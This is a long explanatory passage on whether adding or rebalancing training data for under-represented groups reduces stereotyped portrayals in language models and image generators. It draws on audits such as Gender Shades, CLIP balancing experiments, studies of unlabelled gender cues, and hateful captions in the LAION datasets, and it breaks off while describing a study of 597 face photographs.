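# Does adding more examples of under-represented groups reduce harmful portrayals in generative AI?

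## What representational harm is and why more data seemed to be the cure

Representational harm is harm that a system does through the way it portrays a social group, for instance by stereotyping, demeaning or leaving out its members. Researchers distinguish it from allocative harm, the unequal distribution of jobs, loans, housing and other goods. A hiring program that rejects qualified women does allocative harm, while an image generator that draws nearly every nurse as a woman and nearly every surgeon as a man does representational harm, even if no single picture deprives anyone of a job. The two are connected, since a stereotype about who is competent can affect whom people hire. Researchers have studied allocative harm more, and it is easier to measure because an auditor can count outcomes such as a bank's rejected applications, whereas it is much less clear what to count in a picture.

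Representational harm matters for generative AI because these systems produce so many portrayals of people. Language models write stories, biographies and job references, and image generators draw scenes that users describe. Both often leave some groups out, and often stereotype them when they appear. A common remedy is to raise the number or share of examples of those groups in a model's training data or its output.

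Representational harm comes in several kinds. Stereotyping attaches a narrow set of traits to a whole group. Even a flattering stereotype, such as the "model minority" image of Asian Americans as naturally good at mathematics, can hurt them at school and at work. Demeaning portrayals lower a group's standing, as when search engines showed bail bond advertisements to people searching for names common among Black Americans. Erasure makes a group invisible, for example when an image generator returns only white faces for "a family at dinner". A system can also deny people the right to say who they are. Software that sorts every face into "male" or "female" has no correct answer for a non-binary person, even if it classifies everyone else accurately.

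### Who is shown and how they are shown

Erasure mostly concerns which groups appear, while stereotyping and demeaning concern how they appear. Group share is the proportion of examples or outputs in which a group appears. Portrayal is the traits, roles, settings and words that go with the group when it appears. A developer can change either one without changing the other.

Suppose a developer asks an image generator for 100 pictures of an engineer. Ten show women, and in eight of those the woman smiles at the camera while a man handles the machinery. The developer adjusts the system until 50 of the 100 pictures show women, but in 40 of those the woman still smiles while a man does the work. The share of pictures that show women has risen from 10 to 50 percent, but the woman is still decorative in four out of five of them. The system now produces five times as many stereotyped pictures as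 before.

Someone has to decide even what a group's share should be. The target could be parity or census figures, which are quite different for engineers. There is no such obvious standard for how a group is portrayed, which is one reason researchers disagree about how to measure harm.

### How the models learn about groups

A language model learns by predicting a very large body of text, which developers split into short pieces called tokens. For each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that came next more probable. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, averaged over the whole text. A model minimises this penalty by matching the frequencies in its data. If "she" follows a sentence about a nurse nine times in ten, the model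 minimises the penalty by giving "she" a probability of about 90 percent, whether or not the association is fair.

The skew can grow when the model generates text. Developers often set a model to favour its more likely tokens, which makes the text more coherent. One such setting squares every probability and rescales the results to sum to one, which turns 90 percent into almost 99. Researchers use the term bias amplification for a skew that is stronger in a model's outputs than in its training data.

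Because a model learns by prediction, it also picks up whatever people have written about a group, including the abuse. *LLM Harms* (Chen, Atkinson and colleagues, 2025), a review of 200 publications, cites studies that found hate speech and slurs in text collected from the web and similar material in what models generated.

Most image generators of the past few years learn by removing noise. Developers add random noise to a captioned picture and train a network to predict that noise from the noisy picture and its caption. To make a new picture, the system starts with pure noise and removes a little at a time, using the user's prompt in place of the caption. Prompts leave most details open. For example, "a photo of a doctor" doesn't specify the doctor's sex, age, skin colour or country, so the generator fills in these details with what tended to accompany such captions in training.

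The generator needs a way to relate words to appearances, and many systems use part of a separate image-text model called CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP consists of two networks. One turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other turns text into a list of the same length. During training, the networks process a batch of, say, 1,000 images and their captions, and CLIP computes a similarity score for every image with every caption, a million combinations in all. Training raises the scores of the 1,000 true pairs and lowers the rest. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million pairs from the internet. After training, a matching picture and caption have similar lists of numbers, even if neither was in the training data.

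That lets developers use CLIP's text network to connect prompts to pictures, and the first versions of the popular generator Stable Diffusion used it unchanged. Developers also use CLIP to discard web images whose captions don't fit and to score how well finished pictures match their prompts. An association can therefore enter an image generator in more than one way. If CLIP places the word "doctor" closer to pictures of men than to pictures of women, some of that skew may survive even when the developer has balanced the generator's own training pictures. Newer generators often process the prompt with a large language model, alongside CLIP or in place of it, which has its own associations.

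Post-training follows the main training run and shapes how a model behaves. For language models, Chen and colleagues describe a progression from instruction tuning, where a model imitates good answers to requests, to reinforcement learning from human feedback. In the latter, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which they prefer, and the developer trains the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Later variants drop the second model, or replace many of the human judgements with a written list of principles. A company can therefore change which people appear in a model's stories, and how they are portrayed, without changing the original training text.

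In *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) observe that annotators' social positions influence their judgements, and that a project manager or client with authority over them often chooses which values to favour. They want developers to attend to human concerns at every stage, starting with the choice of data, and not only in a cursory round of post-training.

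Prompt rewriting is a lighter intervention that leaves the image generator unchanged. Before a request reaches the generator, a language model or a fixed rule adds detail to it, so that "a doctor" might become "a South Asian woman who works as a doctor". If the developer switches the rewriting off, each group's share of the images returns to what it was before. A change in a product's outputs is therefore poor evidence of a change in its training data or in the associations the model learned from that data.

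### Why adding data looked like the cure

In 2015 Google's photo application labelled pictures of Black people as gorillas. Developers at Google blamed a training set with too few Black faces, so adding more seemed the obvious remedy. The company instead apologised and blocked the label, and in 2023 the application still could not identify a gorilla.

Three years after that incident, the computer scientists Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) put numbers to the diagnosis in *Gender Shades*, an audit of commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. They first examined two widely used collections of faces and found that 79.6 percent of the people in one and 86.2 percent in the other had lighter skin. Testing on a collection like that can hide a serious failure. If a group makes up 5 percent of a test set and a program gets 35 percent of that group wrong, the failure adds less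 than two percentage points to the overall error rate.

Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built their own test set, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, from photographs of members of parliament in African and European countries. They balanced it by gender and by skin type, graded on a scale dermatologists use, and tested programs from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii (maker of Face++) on it. The error rate reached 34.7 percent for darker-skinned women but never exceeded 0.8 percent for lighter-skinned men.

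Within seven months of the first audit, all three companies had released new versions. Raji and Buolamwini (2019) reran the benchmark in *Actionable Auditing* and found that error on darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, and overall error by 5.72 to 8.3 points. They also tested programs from two companies that the first audit had not covered. Amazon's program misclassified 31.37 percent of darker-skinned women, and the smaller firm Kairos's program misclassified 22.50 percent.

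This is good evidence that vendors could fix the problem quickly once somebody had published it, but weaker evidence that more data fixed it. The auditors measured only the programs' outputs. Microsoft reported at the time that it had expanded and revised its training data and also improved the classifier itself, so the effect of the data alone is unknown. Amazon and Kairos had no earlier score on the benchmark, so their results show where they stood in the second audit but not whether they had been improving without the publicity. Still, the simplest explanation was that the programs failed on kinds of faces that were rare in their training data and improved once more were added, which fits how such classifiers generally behave.

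Applying that reading to generative models also requires assuming that the added pictures are themselves varied. Every photograph in the audit had a correct answer to check the program against. The classifier was held back mainly by scarcity, so more examples of darker-skinned women would help it tell the categories apart for them. But a prompt such as "a street in Lagos" has no single correct picture. More examples teach a generator what pictures with such captions usually look like, and whether that improves its output depends on the pictures. A thousand varied photographs of Lagos should make the output more varied, while a thousand photographs of its poorest districts will make the generator more likely to show the city as a slum.

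Some failures of generative models resemble the errors in *Gender Shades*. A generator that gets a hairstyle or garment wrong because it was trained on few examples probably needs more of them. The gorilla label is partly the same kind of failure, since it was a deeply demeaning recognition error that a program able to recognise Black faces reliably would have made less often. But when a generator draws a group well and recognisably, yet always in the same servile role, a shortage of examples is not the obvious explanation.

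### Stuart Hall on positive images

Media scholars debated a similar remedy long before image generators existed. Film and advertising showed Black people rarely and mostly in a few degrading roles, and one response was to circulate more favourable images. In *The Spectacle of the ‘Other’*, a chapter of a 1997 Open University textbook, the British cultural theorist Stuart Hall argued that positive images widen the range of ways in which Black people appear but do not necessarily displace the negative ones.

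Hall's reasoning is easiest to follow in a lecture from the same year, which Sut Jhally filmed as *Representation & the Media* (1997). Hall starts by claiming that no image has a fixed meaning, because viewers read it against what they expected to see. His example is a photograph of the sprinter Linford Christie, captain of the British Olympic team, with the Union Jack around his shoulders after winning the 100 metres. The picture is striking because many viewers expect a British captain to be white, an expectation they bring to the picture themselves. On this account, a stereotype is an attempt to fix meaning, so that people assume the same few characteristics whenever they see a certain group. People who supply positive images hope to fix a good meaning instead. But if nobody can permanently fix a bad meaning, Hall argues, "it's almost impossible for us to fix good ones" either.

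*Através do olhar da representação*, a close reading of Hall's chapter by the communication scholar Liv Sovik (2020), makes the argument more concrete. She quotes a later text in which Hall and the curator Mark Sealy judged that the strategy had proved insufficient, because reversing the values turned the system of representation upside down but left it in place. Their evidence was sport, fashion, advertising and the music industry, where Black bodies had become visible and admired in ways that confirmed old biological ideas about race. In the terms used above, the group share had risen but the portrayal had stayed narrow. Sovik also notes Hall's point that even well-intentioned abolitionist campaigners depicted Black people through a few simplified features.

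In the lecture, Hall called it "very important" to increase the range of identities that people see represented, but he denied that this would be enough. He preferred work that takes a stereotype apart from within, though he did not guarantee that this would succeed either.

Hall was writing about human viewers, with their fantasies and their history. A generative model has neither and responds to frequencies, which in one respect makes adding pictures more promising than he thought. Suppose a model is trained on 1,000 pictures of a group, and 700 of them show the same stereotype. Adding 1,000 pictures without the stereotype would halve the rate, from 70 percent to 35. But the model could still learn from the original 700, which is close to what Hall meant by widening without displacing. If the new pictures came from the same sources as the old ones, the rate would stay at 70 percent and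 the model would have twice as many examples of the stereotype. We can therefore predict little from the number of added examples without knowing what they show and who chose them.

Developers and researchers have tried to raise representation in several ways. Some of them change the training data:

- They balance an existing dataset, by resampling or reweighting it until groups reach a target share or until traits no longer go with particular groups.
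- They collect more material from the web, in the hope that a larger collection will also be a more varied one.
- They add examples that members of the group have made or chosen themselves.
- They add machine-made examples, including copies of existing ones with only the group changed, such as "he" to "she".

Others work on the outputs. Post-training can change how often a group appears in a model's text, enough that women become the majority in generated biographies. Developers of image generators can rewrite the user's prompt or instruct the system to show more kinds of people, without changing the underlying model.

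## What balancing a dataset changes and what it leaves in place

Developers may balance a dataset to bring each group to its target share, or to break the link between a group and a trait, for example by making nursing as common among the men in the data as among the women. Achieving one aim doesn't guarantee the other, because a dataset with equal numbers of men and women can still contain almost no male nurses.

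### Representation bias and association bias

Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP the Bias*, define a measure for each aim. Representation bias is the distance between a group's share of the data and its target share:

representation bias = max over groups k of | πₖ − pₖ |

Here pₖ is the proportion of examples in which group k appears, and πₖ is the target proportion, which can be set to any value. The bars give the size of the difference, ignoring its sign, and "max" takes the largest difference across all groups. If the target is half men and half women, and men make up 80 percent of the people pictured, representation bias is |0.5 − 0.8| = 0.3. Groups may overlap, so one picture can count towards a gender, an age group and a skin tone.

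Association bias is the difference between groups in how often a trait goes with them:

association bias = max over groups k and traits r of | P(r, given k) − P(r, given not k) |

To measure a dataset's association bias, researchers compare how often a trait appears among examples of one group with how often it appears among all other examples. If 30 percent of the women in a dataset are nurses, compared with 5 percent of everyone else, the difference is 25 percentage points. The dataset's association bias is the largest such difference across all the groups and traits that researchers have labelled, so it excludes unlabelled traits.

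The same definitions work for a trained model if we replace the proportions in the data with the average probabilities the model assigns. A picture of an empty car park contains no evidence about gender, so a model without representation bias should assign the labels "man" and "woman" the same average probability across pictures like it.

### What happens when a developer adds biographies of women

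A hypothetical dataset has 1,000 short biographies, 200 of women and 800 of men. Caring words such as "warm" or "nurturing" appear in 60 percent of the women's biographies and 20 percent of the men's. If the target is equal numbers of women and men, representation bias is the gap between women's target share and their actual share, |0.5 − 0.2| = 0.3. Association bias is the gap between the rates of caring words in women's and men's biographies, |0.6 − 0.2| = 0.4, or 40 percentage points.

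A developer now adds 600 biographies of women from the same source. The collection then holds 800 biographies each of women and men, so representation bias is zero. But caring words also appear in 60 percent of the new biographies, so the gap remains 40 points. Before the addition, a model that copies the frequencies in its data would use caring words about women in 120 of every 1,000 biographies it wrote (60 percent of 200). After the addition, it would do so in 300 (60 percent of 500).

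The result depends on what the added biographies contain:

| Change to the data | Women's share | Women's biographies with caring words | Gap to men's | Caring women per 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 60% | 40 points | 120 |
| Add 600 from the same source | 50% | 60% | 40 points | 300 |
| Add 600 that use caring words at the men's rate (20%) | 50% | 30% | 10 points | 150 |
| Add 600 that use caring words at a rate of about 6.7% | 50% | 20% | 0 | 100 |
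| Drop 600 men's biographies, keeping most of the caring ones | 50% | 60% | 0 | 300 |

Adding biographies that describe women exactly as the source describes men doesn't close the gap, because the original 200 are still in the dataset. To match the men's rate, only 160 of the 800 biographies of women could use caring words. The original set already has 120 that do, so only 40 of the 600 new ones could, or about 6.7 percent. The developer would have to find or write biographies of women that use caring words far less often than the men's do. A developer could reasonably refuse to overcorrect the new texts just to even out the average.

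The last row of the table reaches zero on both measures without any added texts. The developer keeps all 200 women and picks 200 men to match them, 120 whose biographies use caring words and 80 whose biographies don't. The women's biographies are unchanged, but association bias disappears because the selected men are described as caring as often as the women are. That may be a good outcome for a trait like warmth, which no longer distinguishes women from men in the data. It would not help if the source described women in a degrading way and the developer selected equally degrading biographies of men. The method also discards 600 of the original 1,000 texts.

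### What a larger number of examples does fix

The number of examples does matter when a group is rare, because a rate measured on a few examples is unreliable. Its standard error, the typical distance between the measured rate and the rate in the source, is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the rate and n is the number of examples. With a rate of 60 percent and 20 examples, the standard error is about 11 points, so the measured rate could easily be 50 or 70 percent. With 2,000 examples, the standard error is about 1 point.

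The extra 1,980 examples give a more precise estimate of what the source contains. If a fair-minded biographer would have used caring words for only 35 percent of these women, the larger sample would still show a figure near 60 percent, and a model trained on it would reproduce the skew more accurately than one trained on 20 examples.

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, worked out when more examples of a group lower a model's error on that group. They model the error as a sum:

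error on group g ≈ σ² × (examples of g)^(−p) + τ² × (all examples)^(−q) + δ

The σ term shrinks as the dataset gains examples of the group itself. The τ term shrinks as the dataset gains examples of any group, since much of what a model learns from one group applies to others. The constant δ is the error that remains however large the dataset is. These values can differ between groups, and a developer can estimate them by training on subsets of different sizes.

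Rolf and colleagues estimated how error on a group depends on the number of examples from that group and on the total amount of data, and they found large differences across five datasets. One task was to tell whether the animal or vehicle in a picture travels by air or by land. Error on animals depended almost entirely on the number of animal pictures, and they estimated that doubling that number cuts the part of the error that depends on it by about 28 percent. Another task was to predict from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000. Error on women depended more on the total amount of data, and doubling the number of women cuts the corresponding part of the error by an estimated 1 percent. Rolf and colleagues warn that quite different values fit the same results, so the contrast between the tasks is more trustworthy than either percentage.

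In one set of experiments, researchers held the total size of each dataset fixed and varied only the groups' shares. On pictures of animals and vehicles, overall error rose sharply when animals made up less than 10 percent or more than 80 percent of the training data. On photographs of skin lesions, it rose when patients aged 55 and over made up less than 20 percent. Between those extremes, overall error hardly changed, although the errors on each group could change considerably. Giving extra weight to a small group's examples helped most when there were very few of them, but it helped less than having more examples to begin with. On a dataset of book reviews, reweighting made predictions worse.

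Under the same model, accuracy alone can be a reason to over-represent minorities. If two groups are equally hard to learn and the exponent p is 1, a group that makes up 10 percent of the population should make up 25 percent of the training data to minimise the average error across everyone. This is because an extra example reduces error more for a group with few examples than for a group with many.

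Balancing a dataset helps some groups and barely helps others. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) relates the difference to how separable the groups are in a model's internal representation, which a developer can estimate before paying for new data. This hypothesis matched results across several datasets and models. The paper rejects the usual assumption that a group with little data or poor results always gains from more data, but warns that companies could use the finding as an excuse not to invest in data about marginalised groups.

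Rolf and colleagues assume that the task is well specified and that the evaluation is meaningful for every group. This assumption holds for a skin lesion, which is either malignant or not, but not for the biographies, where the model that comes closest to the source's 60 percent has the lowest error.

### Balancing the data for CLIP

The largest direct test of balancing used CLIP, the image-text model that helps many generators interpret prompts. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained more than 150 CLIP models, each on a billion image-text pairs from WebLI, a Google collection of web images.

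To balance the data, the researchers gave each pair a weight between 0 and 1 and used it as the chance of keeping the pair. An algorithm chose the weights, aiming for target shares of perceived men and women and for no correlation between gender and occupation in the weighted data. It penalised violations of these conditions rather than forbidding them, because it can't always satisfy all of them at once. It needed to discard only about 10 percent of the pairs, far less than in the biographies example, presumably because so many web images show no people.

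They also prepared another version of the data to deal with proxies, which are features through which a model can relearn a link that a developer has removed. For example, even if pilots in the data are no longer mostly men, a model may still link pilots to men if machines elsewhere in the data appear mostly with men, because a cockpit looks like a machine. The team asked a language model to suggest proxies, such as "computer" and "briefcase", and removed their correlation with gender as well.

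The researchers trained each model on the original dataset, a balanced version, or one followed by the other. In the mixed runs, they switched after 10 or 90 percent of training, so they could compare a model trained on balanced data only at the end with one trained on it only at the start.

To measure representation bias, the researchers used 8,000 pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection of mostly objects and animals, and tested whether each model matched them better with "man" or "woman". Models trained on the original data leaned towards "man". Adding more of that data didn't reduce the lean, but balancing it did. Balancing the proxies too reduced the lean further in some models, especially large ones trained on a lot of data. Balanced data largely corrected the lean even when it made up only the last 10 percent of training, and a final stretch on the original data could undo earlier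 balancing.

Associations between gender and occupation responded differently. The team measured them on three collections of photographs of people by checking how much more readily a model applied the name of an occupation to one gender than the other. Longer training on the original data strengthened these associations. Balancing weakened them, but only gradually. The effect depended on how long a model trained on balanced data, not on whether that training came first or last, so a short correction at the end did little.

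The experiments don't explain this contrast. One plausible reason is that a general lean towards "man" is a single tendency that a little training can shift, whereas occupational stereotypes consist of many separate links between gender and particular jobs, each of which needs its own examples. Late fine-tuning is the cheapest way to use balanced data, but developers who tested only each group's share of the outputs would conclude that it had worked while most of the stereotyping remained.

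The proxies created a second conflict between the two aims. Removing their correlation with gender reduced representation bias but left occupational associations more biased than ordinary balancing did. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues think the added conditions competed with the original ones, so the algorithm satisfied the rule about occupations less well. Developers can't assume that balancing more attributes will reduce both kinds of bias.

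After balancing, the models could tell pictures of men from pictures of women about as well as before, so they could still match a caption about a mother to the right photograph. Because balancing had removed more pictures with people than without, the models became slightly better at classifying objects and animals but worse at matching captions to photographs, many of which show people.

A further pair of models, trained on ten times as much data with poorly matched captions filtered out, avoided that drawback. They used SigLIP, a variant of CLIP that scores each image-caption pair separately. Each model was given one picture of a man and one of a woman and had to choose which was, say, the nurse. For the most skewed occupation, the gap between how often the model chose the man and how often it chose the woman fell from 38.8 to 29.9 points on one collection of faces, from 38.2 to 33.7 on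 another, and from 28.4 to 20.5 on photographs of people in everyday settings. Object recognition and caption matching improved slightly.

These gains are real, but about 70 to 90 percent of the gap remained in models trained on balanced data from the start. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues conclude that balancing is "insufficient" for fair behaviour in later uses. They recommend balancing data from the start of training and combining this with changes to the training method and the finished model's outputs.

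Google DeepMind later used the same balancing method in a public release. Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025) report in *SigLIP 2* that representation bias fell from 35.5 to 7.3 percent in one of the larger models, but only from 35.6 to 19.4 percent in a smaller one. A bias of 35.5 percent means that the old version preferred "men" for an unrelated picture more than 85 percent of the time. The team changed much else in the training at the same time, so balancing may not explain the whole drop. They also applied the method to associations between gender and occupation, but report no score for those. They did not balance for income, and the larger model's accuracy on photographs of household objects still varied by 31.1 points between income levels, compared with 32.0 in its predecessor.

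### Cues that nobody labelled

Proxies are a general obstacle to balancing because developers can only balance what someone has labelled. In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) showed how much bias can remain after balancing. They used two collections of photographs, COCO, which labels 80 kinds of object, and imSitu, which labels actions such as cooking. In imSitu, women cook twice as often as men, and earlier researchers had found that models trained on it predicted cooking three times as often for women as for men.

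To measure how much labels reveal about gender, Wang and colleagues trained a program, which they call an attacker, to guess from a picture's labels alone whether it showed a man or a woman. With equal numbers of men and women, random guessing is right half the time, so any accuracy above 50 percent is leakage. They then trained a second attacker on the outputs of a model that had learned to recognise the objects or actions in the pictures. If the second attacker is more accurate than the first, the model has amplified the labels' link with gender.

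Random errors make gender harder to guess, so the researchers had to account for the model's mistakes to make a fair comparison. They flipped correct labels at random until the labels were as inaccurate as the model's predictions, measured leakage again, and subtracted the result from the model's leakage. They then removed pictures until men and women appeared about equally often with every label, retrained the models, and repeated the test.

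| Training data | Pictures | Gender guessed from labels | Gender guessed from model outputs | Amplification | Recognition score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, original | 22,826 | 67.7% | 70.5% | 9.9 points | 53.8 |
| COCO, balanced | 6,156 | 53.2% | 63.2% | 10.4 points | 42.9 |
| imSitu, original | 24,301 | 68.3% | 76.9% | 20.5 points | 40.1 |
| imSitu, balanced | 14,684 | 54.0% | 74.8% | 21.6 points | 33.9 |

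After balancing, the labels revealed almost nothing about gender, but an attacker could still guess gender from the model's outputs. By the researchers' measure, the model amplified bias as much as before. Balancing also removed almost three quarters of the COCO model's training pictures and made the model much less accurate.

Balancing did reduce leakage from the models' outputs, though the finding is often quoted as if it had achieved nothing. Leakage fell from 70.5 to 63.2 percent on COCO, but by only 2 points on imSitu. The comparison between model and data is also imperfect, because the attacker on the model's side worked with numerical scores, while the one on the data's side had only yes-or-no labels, which carry less information. Some of the measured amplification may come from that difference. But the difference is the same before and after balancing, so it doesn't explain why balancing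 failed to reduce amplification.

Wang and colleagues suspect that unlabelled cues cause the remaining bias. Suppose men and women cook equally often in the balanced pictures, but unlabelled children are often in the kitchen. The model learns to associate children with cooking. Because children appear more often with women than with men across the whole collection, the model predicts cooking too often for women, even though the cooking labels are balanced.

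In *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, Meister, Zhao and colleagues looked for cues to gender in two large image collections, COCO and OpenImages. They hid parts of each picture and trained a program to guess the labelled gender from what was left. Its score was how often it rated a random picture of a woman as more likely to show a woman than a random picture of a man, so chance was 50 percent. The program scored 93.4 percent on whole COCO pictures and still scored 70.8 percent when a rectangle completely covered each person.

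A simple program given only the average amounts of red, green and blue in a picture scored 58 percent on COCO and 59.1 on OpenImages at telling pictures of men from pictures of women. Meister and colleagues suggest this is because many pictures of men show grassy sports fields, while many pictures of women are close-ups of people with lighter skin. Using only a person's pose, with size and position removed, also gave 58 percent, as did using only a list of which of ten randomly chosen objects were present. When they repeated the experiments that hid the person or the background, this time using equal numbers of men and women, they got similar results, so the cues do not depend on one gender being more common.

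They don't claim that all these cues are harmful, or that every model trained on the pictures will use them. A score of 58 is only a little better than chance. The finding matters because there are so many separate cues. A developer could balance every object in COCO and still leave the differences in colour, pose and distance from the camera, and many of these can't be removed without damaging the picture.

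Wang and colleagues had proposed removing the cues inside the model. During training, a second program is trained to predict gender from the model's internal features, and the model is penalized whenever the prediction is correct. On the unbalanced COCO pictures, this cut amplification from 9.9 to 4.6 points and lowered the recognition score by only about one point, a much better trade-off than discarding pictures. But Meister and colleagues found that a version of the method that blanks out parts of the picture itself had to erase much of the scene to hide gender, and nearly 77 percent of the blanked-out area was background. They advise developers to decide which cues are acceptable for a given use and to test performance separately for each group.

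Later work with newer models is somewhat more favourable to balancing. In *Resampled Datasets Are Not Enough*, Hirota, Andrews and colleagues (2024) repeated pictures with rare combinations of gender and object instead of discarding common ones. On COCO this lowered excess leakage by about a quarter in each of three image classifiers, for example from 13.4 to 9.7 points in the oldest, though recognition again became less accurate. They also tested three captioning programs, which are closer to generators because they produce text. Repeating pictures improved two programs' bias scores, where zero is ideal, from 4.7 to 3.0 and from 4.7 to 1.6, but worsened the third's from 2.2 to 3.5. Balancing each object by gender can still leave combinations of objects unbalanced. A dataset may show dogs, pizzas and couches equally often with men and women, yet show all three together mostly with men.

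### From classifiers to generators

Most of these experiments test encoders, which turn pictures and text into numbers, and classifiers, which attach labels. Neither produces pictures of people or text about them. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues say they studied "contrastive (not generative) models", partly because those are easier to analyse. Their results are relevant to image generators that use an encoder to interpret prompts, but those generators also learn from their own training pictures.

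Unlabelled cues may matter more in a generator than in a classifier. In a classifier, a cue such as a pose does harm only if it leads to a wrong label. A generator has to draw the pose, so the cue becomes part of the portrayal. Meister and colleagues found that the program associated men with smaller figures in action, and women with larger figures standing still. If a generator learned from balanced pictures of that kind, half the people it drew would be women, but they would tend to stand still while the men played sport.

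Evidence about generators so far is mostly correlational. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used automatic methods to label the perceived gender and ethnicity of nearly 200 million people in a public collection of captioned web images. About 42 percent were labeled as men and 35 percent as women, with the rest mixed or unclear. Where ethnicity was visible, white people were the largest group, about four times as numerous as Black people, the next largest.

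The captions also differed between groups. Among pictures whose captions contained words related to crime, the share of people perceived as Black was 51 percent higher than in the whole collection, the share perceived as Middle Eastern was about three times as high, and the share perceived as white was 22 percent lower. These labels are uncertain because human judges often disagreed about ethnicity, but a difference as large as the one for Middle Eastern people is hard to explain by labelling errors alone. Balancing each group's share of the dataset would leave these differences in captions in place.

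Girrbach and colleagues then tested whether such patterns predict what an image generator produces. They took thousands of words for occupations, social roles and qualities, and used two early versions of Stable Diffusion to generate up to 100 usable pictures for each. They counted the women in these pictures and compared the result with the share of women in web pictures whose captions contained the same word. A straight line fitted to the results accounted for about 64 percent of the variation between words, and a similar test on CLIP gave 57 to 71 percent.

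That is strong evidence that generators pick up much of their gender bias from the data. The 64 percent figure describes how well the data predict which words lean towards women and which towards men, not how much bias balancing would remove. A model could rank the words in nearly the same order as the data and still exaggerate every difference. Also, the Stable Diffusion models were trained on parts of a larger, related collection, not the one the researchers labelled.

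It is hard to establish whether Stable Diffusion exaggerates the gender imbalances in its training data. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) reports that a simple comparison between training pictures and generated ones for the same occupations showed average amplification of 12.57 percent, but cautions against relying on that comparison. Prompts in such tests are deliberately vague, while training captions often contain more detail, including words that indicate gender, so part of the apparent amplification may come from comparing different kinds of text.

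An experiment would settle more than these comparisons can. Researchers would train the same generator on the original data, on data with equal group shares, and on data in which traits are no longer associated with particular groups, then compare who appears and how they are portrayed. Such published experiments seem to be rare, even in 2025 and 2026, probably because of cost and limited access. *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization* (2026) notes that retraining methods, including data rebalancing, need access to a model's data or internal parameters and often expensive fine-tuning, which rules them out for most commercial systems.

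*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) describes the closest recent test for language models, in which small models were trained from scratch on text that paired every sentence containing a gendered word with a gender-swapped copy. Bias normally grew steadily during training, and the balanced text largely prevented that growth. Repeating the same number of randomly chosen sentences reduced bias only slightly, so the benefit came from the balance and not from the extra text. However, swapping evens out traits as well as numbers, since every sentence about a caring woman gains a copy about a caring man. The result therefore doesn't show that equal group shares would have been enough.

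Balancing a dataset by one feature can also leave it unbalanced by gender. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026), researchers further trained a language model on 27,752 human-written biographies, with every profession equally common. They balanced the professions so that the more common ones would not distort the results, and did not aim to balance gender within each profession. On a scale from 0 for an even split to 1 for a single gender, the gender imbalance in the test biographies was 0.204 for teachers and 0.654 for fashion and other models.

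The evidence is less complete for ethnicity than for gender. Girrbach and colleagues could not reach a conclusion about ethnic bias in the models, because too few of the words they tested appeared often enough with people who were not white. They propose controlled tests on rebalanced data as the next step.

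## Collecting more data from the web

Balancing a dataset requires labels and often means discarding examples. An easier approach is to collect much more data from the web, in the hope that a large enough dataset will include everyone. This adds examples of every group, but each picture keeps the caption and context it had on its web page. A dataset five times as large may therefore contain five times as many pictures of Middle Eastern men with guns.

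Girrbach and colleagues had a model describe each person they had labelled in LAION-400M, then looked for topics that were unusually common for each group. These included weapons and the military for Middle Eastern men, and vegetables and markets for Southeast Asian women. For white women they included pregnancy and flowers, which have nothing to do with ethnicity. The researchers take this as a sign that white people are the default in the dataset. Among the original web captions with a positive or negative tone, 40 percent of those for people perceived as Middle Eastern were negative, the highest share of any ethnic group.

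A larger dataset can make up for random mistakes but not for stereotypes, which don't cancel out because they all lean in the same direction. *Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) quotes researchers at Google who argued that a larger dataset could replace "heavy work on data curation and annotation". This works when a few captions call a dog a cat or a lamp, because the many correct captions outweigh them.

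### Hateful captions in two LAION datasets

LAION-400M and its successor LAION-2B-en are datasets of images paired with alt text, the short descriptions that web pages attach to pictures. Both come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. LAION-2B-en has 2.32 billion English pairs, more than five times as many as LAION-400M, and early versions of Stable Diffusion were trained on it.

Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues sampled 3.2 million captions from the smaller dataset and 12.8 million from the larger. They used a program called pysentimiento to score each caption from 0 to 1 for hateful, targeted and aggressive speech, and counted a caption if any score exceeded 0.5. These captions made up 0.298 percent of those sampled from the smaller dataset and 0.344 percent of those from the larger.

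That is a relative increase of about 15 percent. The paper's headline figure of nearly 12 percent is a more conservative estimate because it is calculated from the top of the margin of error for the smaller dataset and the bottom of the margin for the larger. The number of flagged captions rose from about 1.2 million to about 8 million. Most of that rise is due to the larger dataset's size, since it would have contained about 7 million flagged captions even at the old rate.

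The comparison can't show whether size caused the higher rate, because the filtering was also looser for the larger dataset. LAION used CLIP to discard pairs whose caption didn't fit the picture, and it lowered the required similarity score from 0.30 for the first dataset to 0.28 for the second. Birhane and colleagues mention the lower threshold as a possible explanation, and they also suspect that the larger dataset drew more heavily on low-quality parts of the archive.

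The measure also covers only part of representational harm. It detects open abuse in captions but would miss a set of polite captions that all describe women as somebody's wife. The program may also make mistakes. Earlier researchers found that hate-speech classifiers are substantially more likely to flag tweets as abusive when they are in African-American English, and nobody appears to have tested pysentimiento on different varieties of English.

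### What the models called 597 faces

In a second study, *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024) examined how the larger dataset affected models trained on it. They tested 14 publicly available CLIP models, some trained on LAION-400M and some on the larger LAION-2B-en, using 597 photographs from the Chicago Face Database. The people photographed had consented, were paid, and chose their own race and gender from a short list. They all wear the same grey T-shirt and a neutral expression, so clothing and expression can't explain differences in the results between groups.

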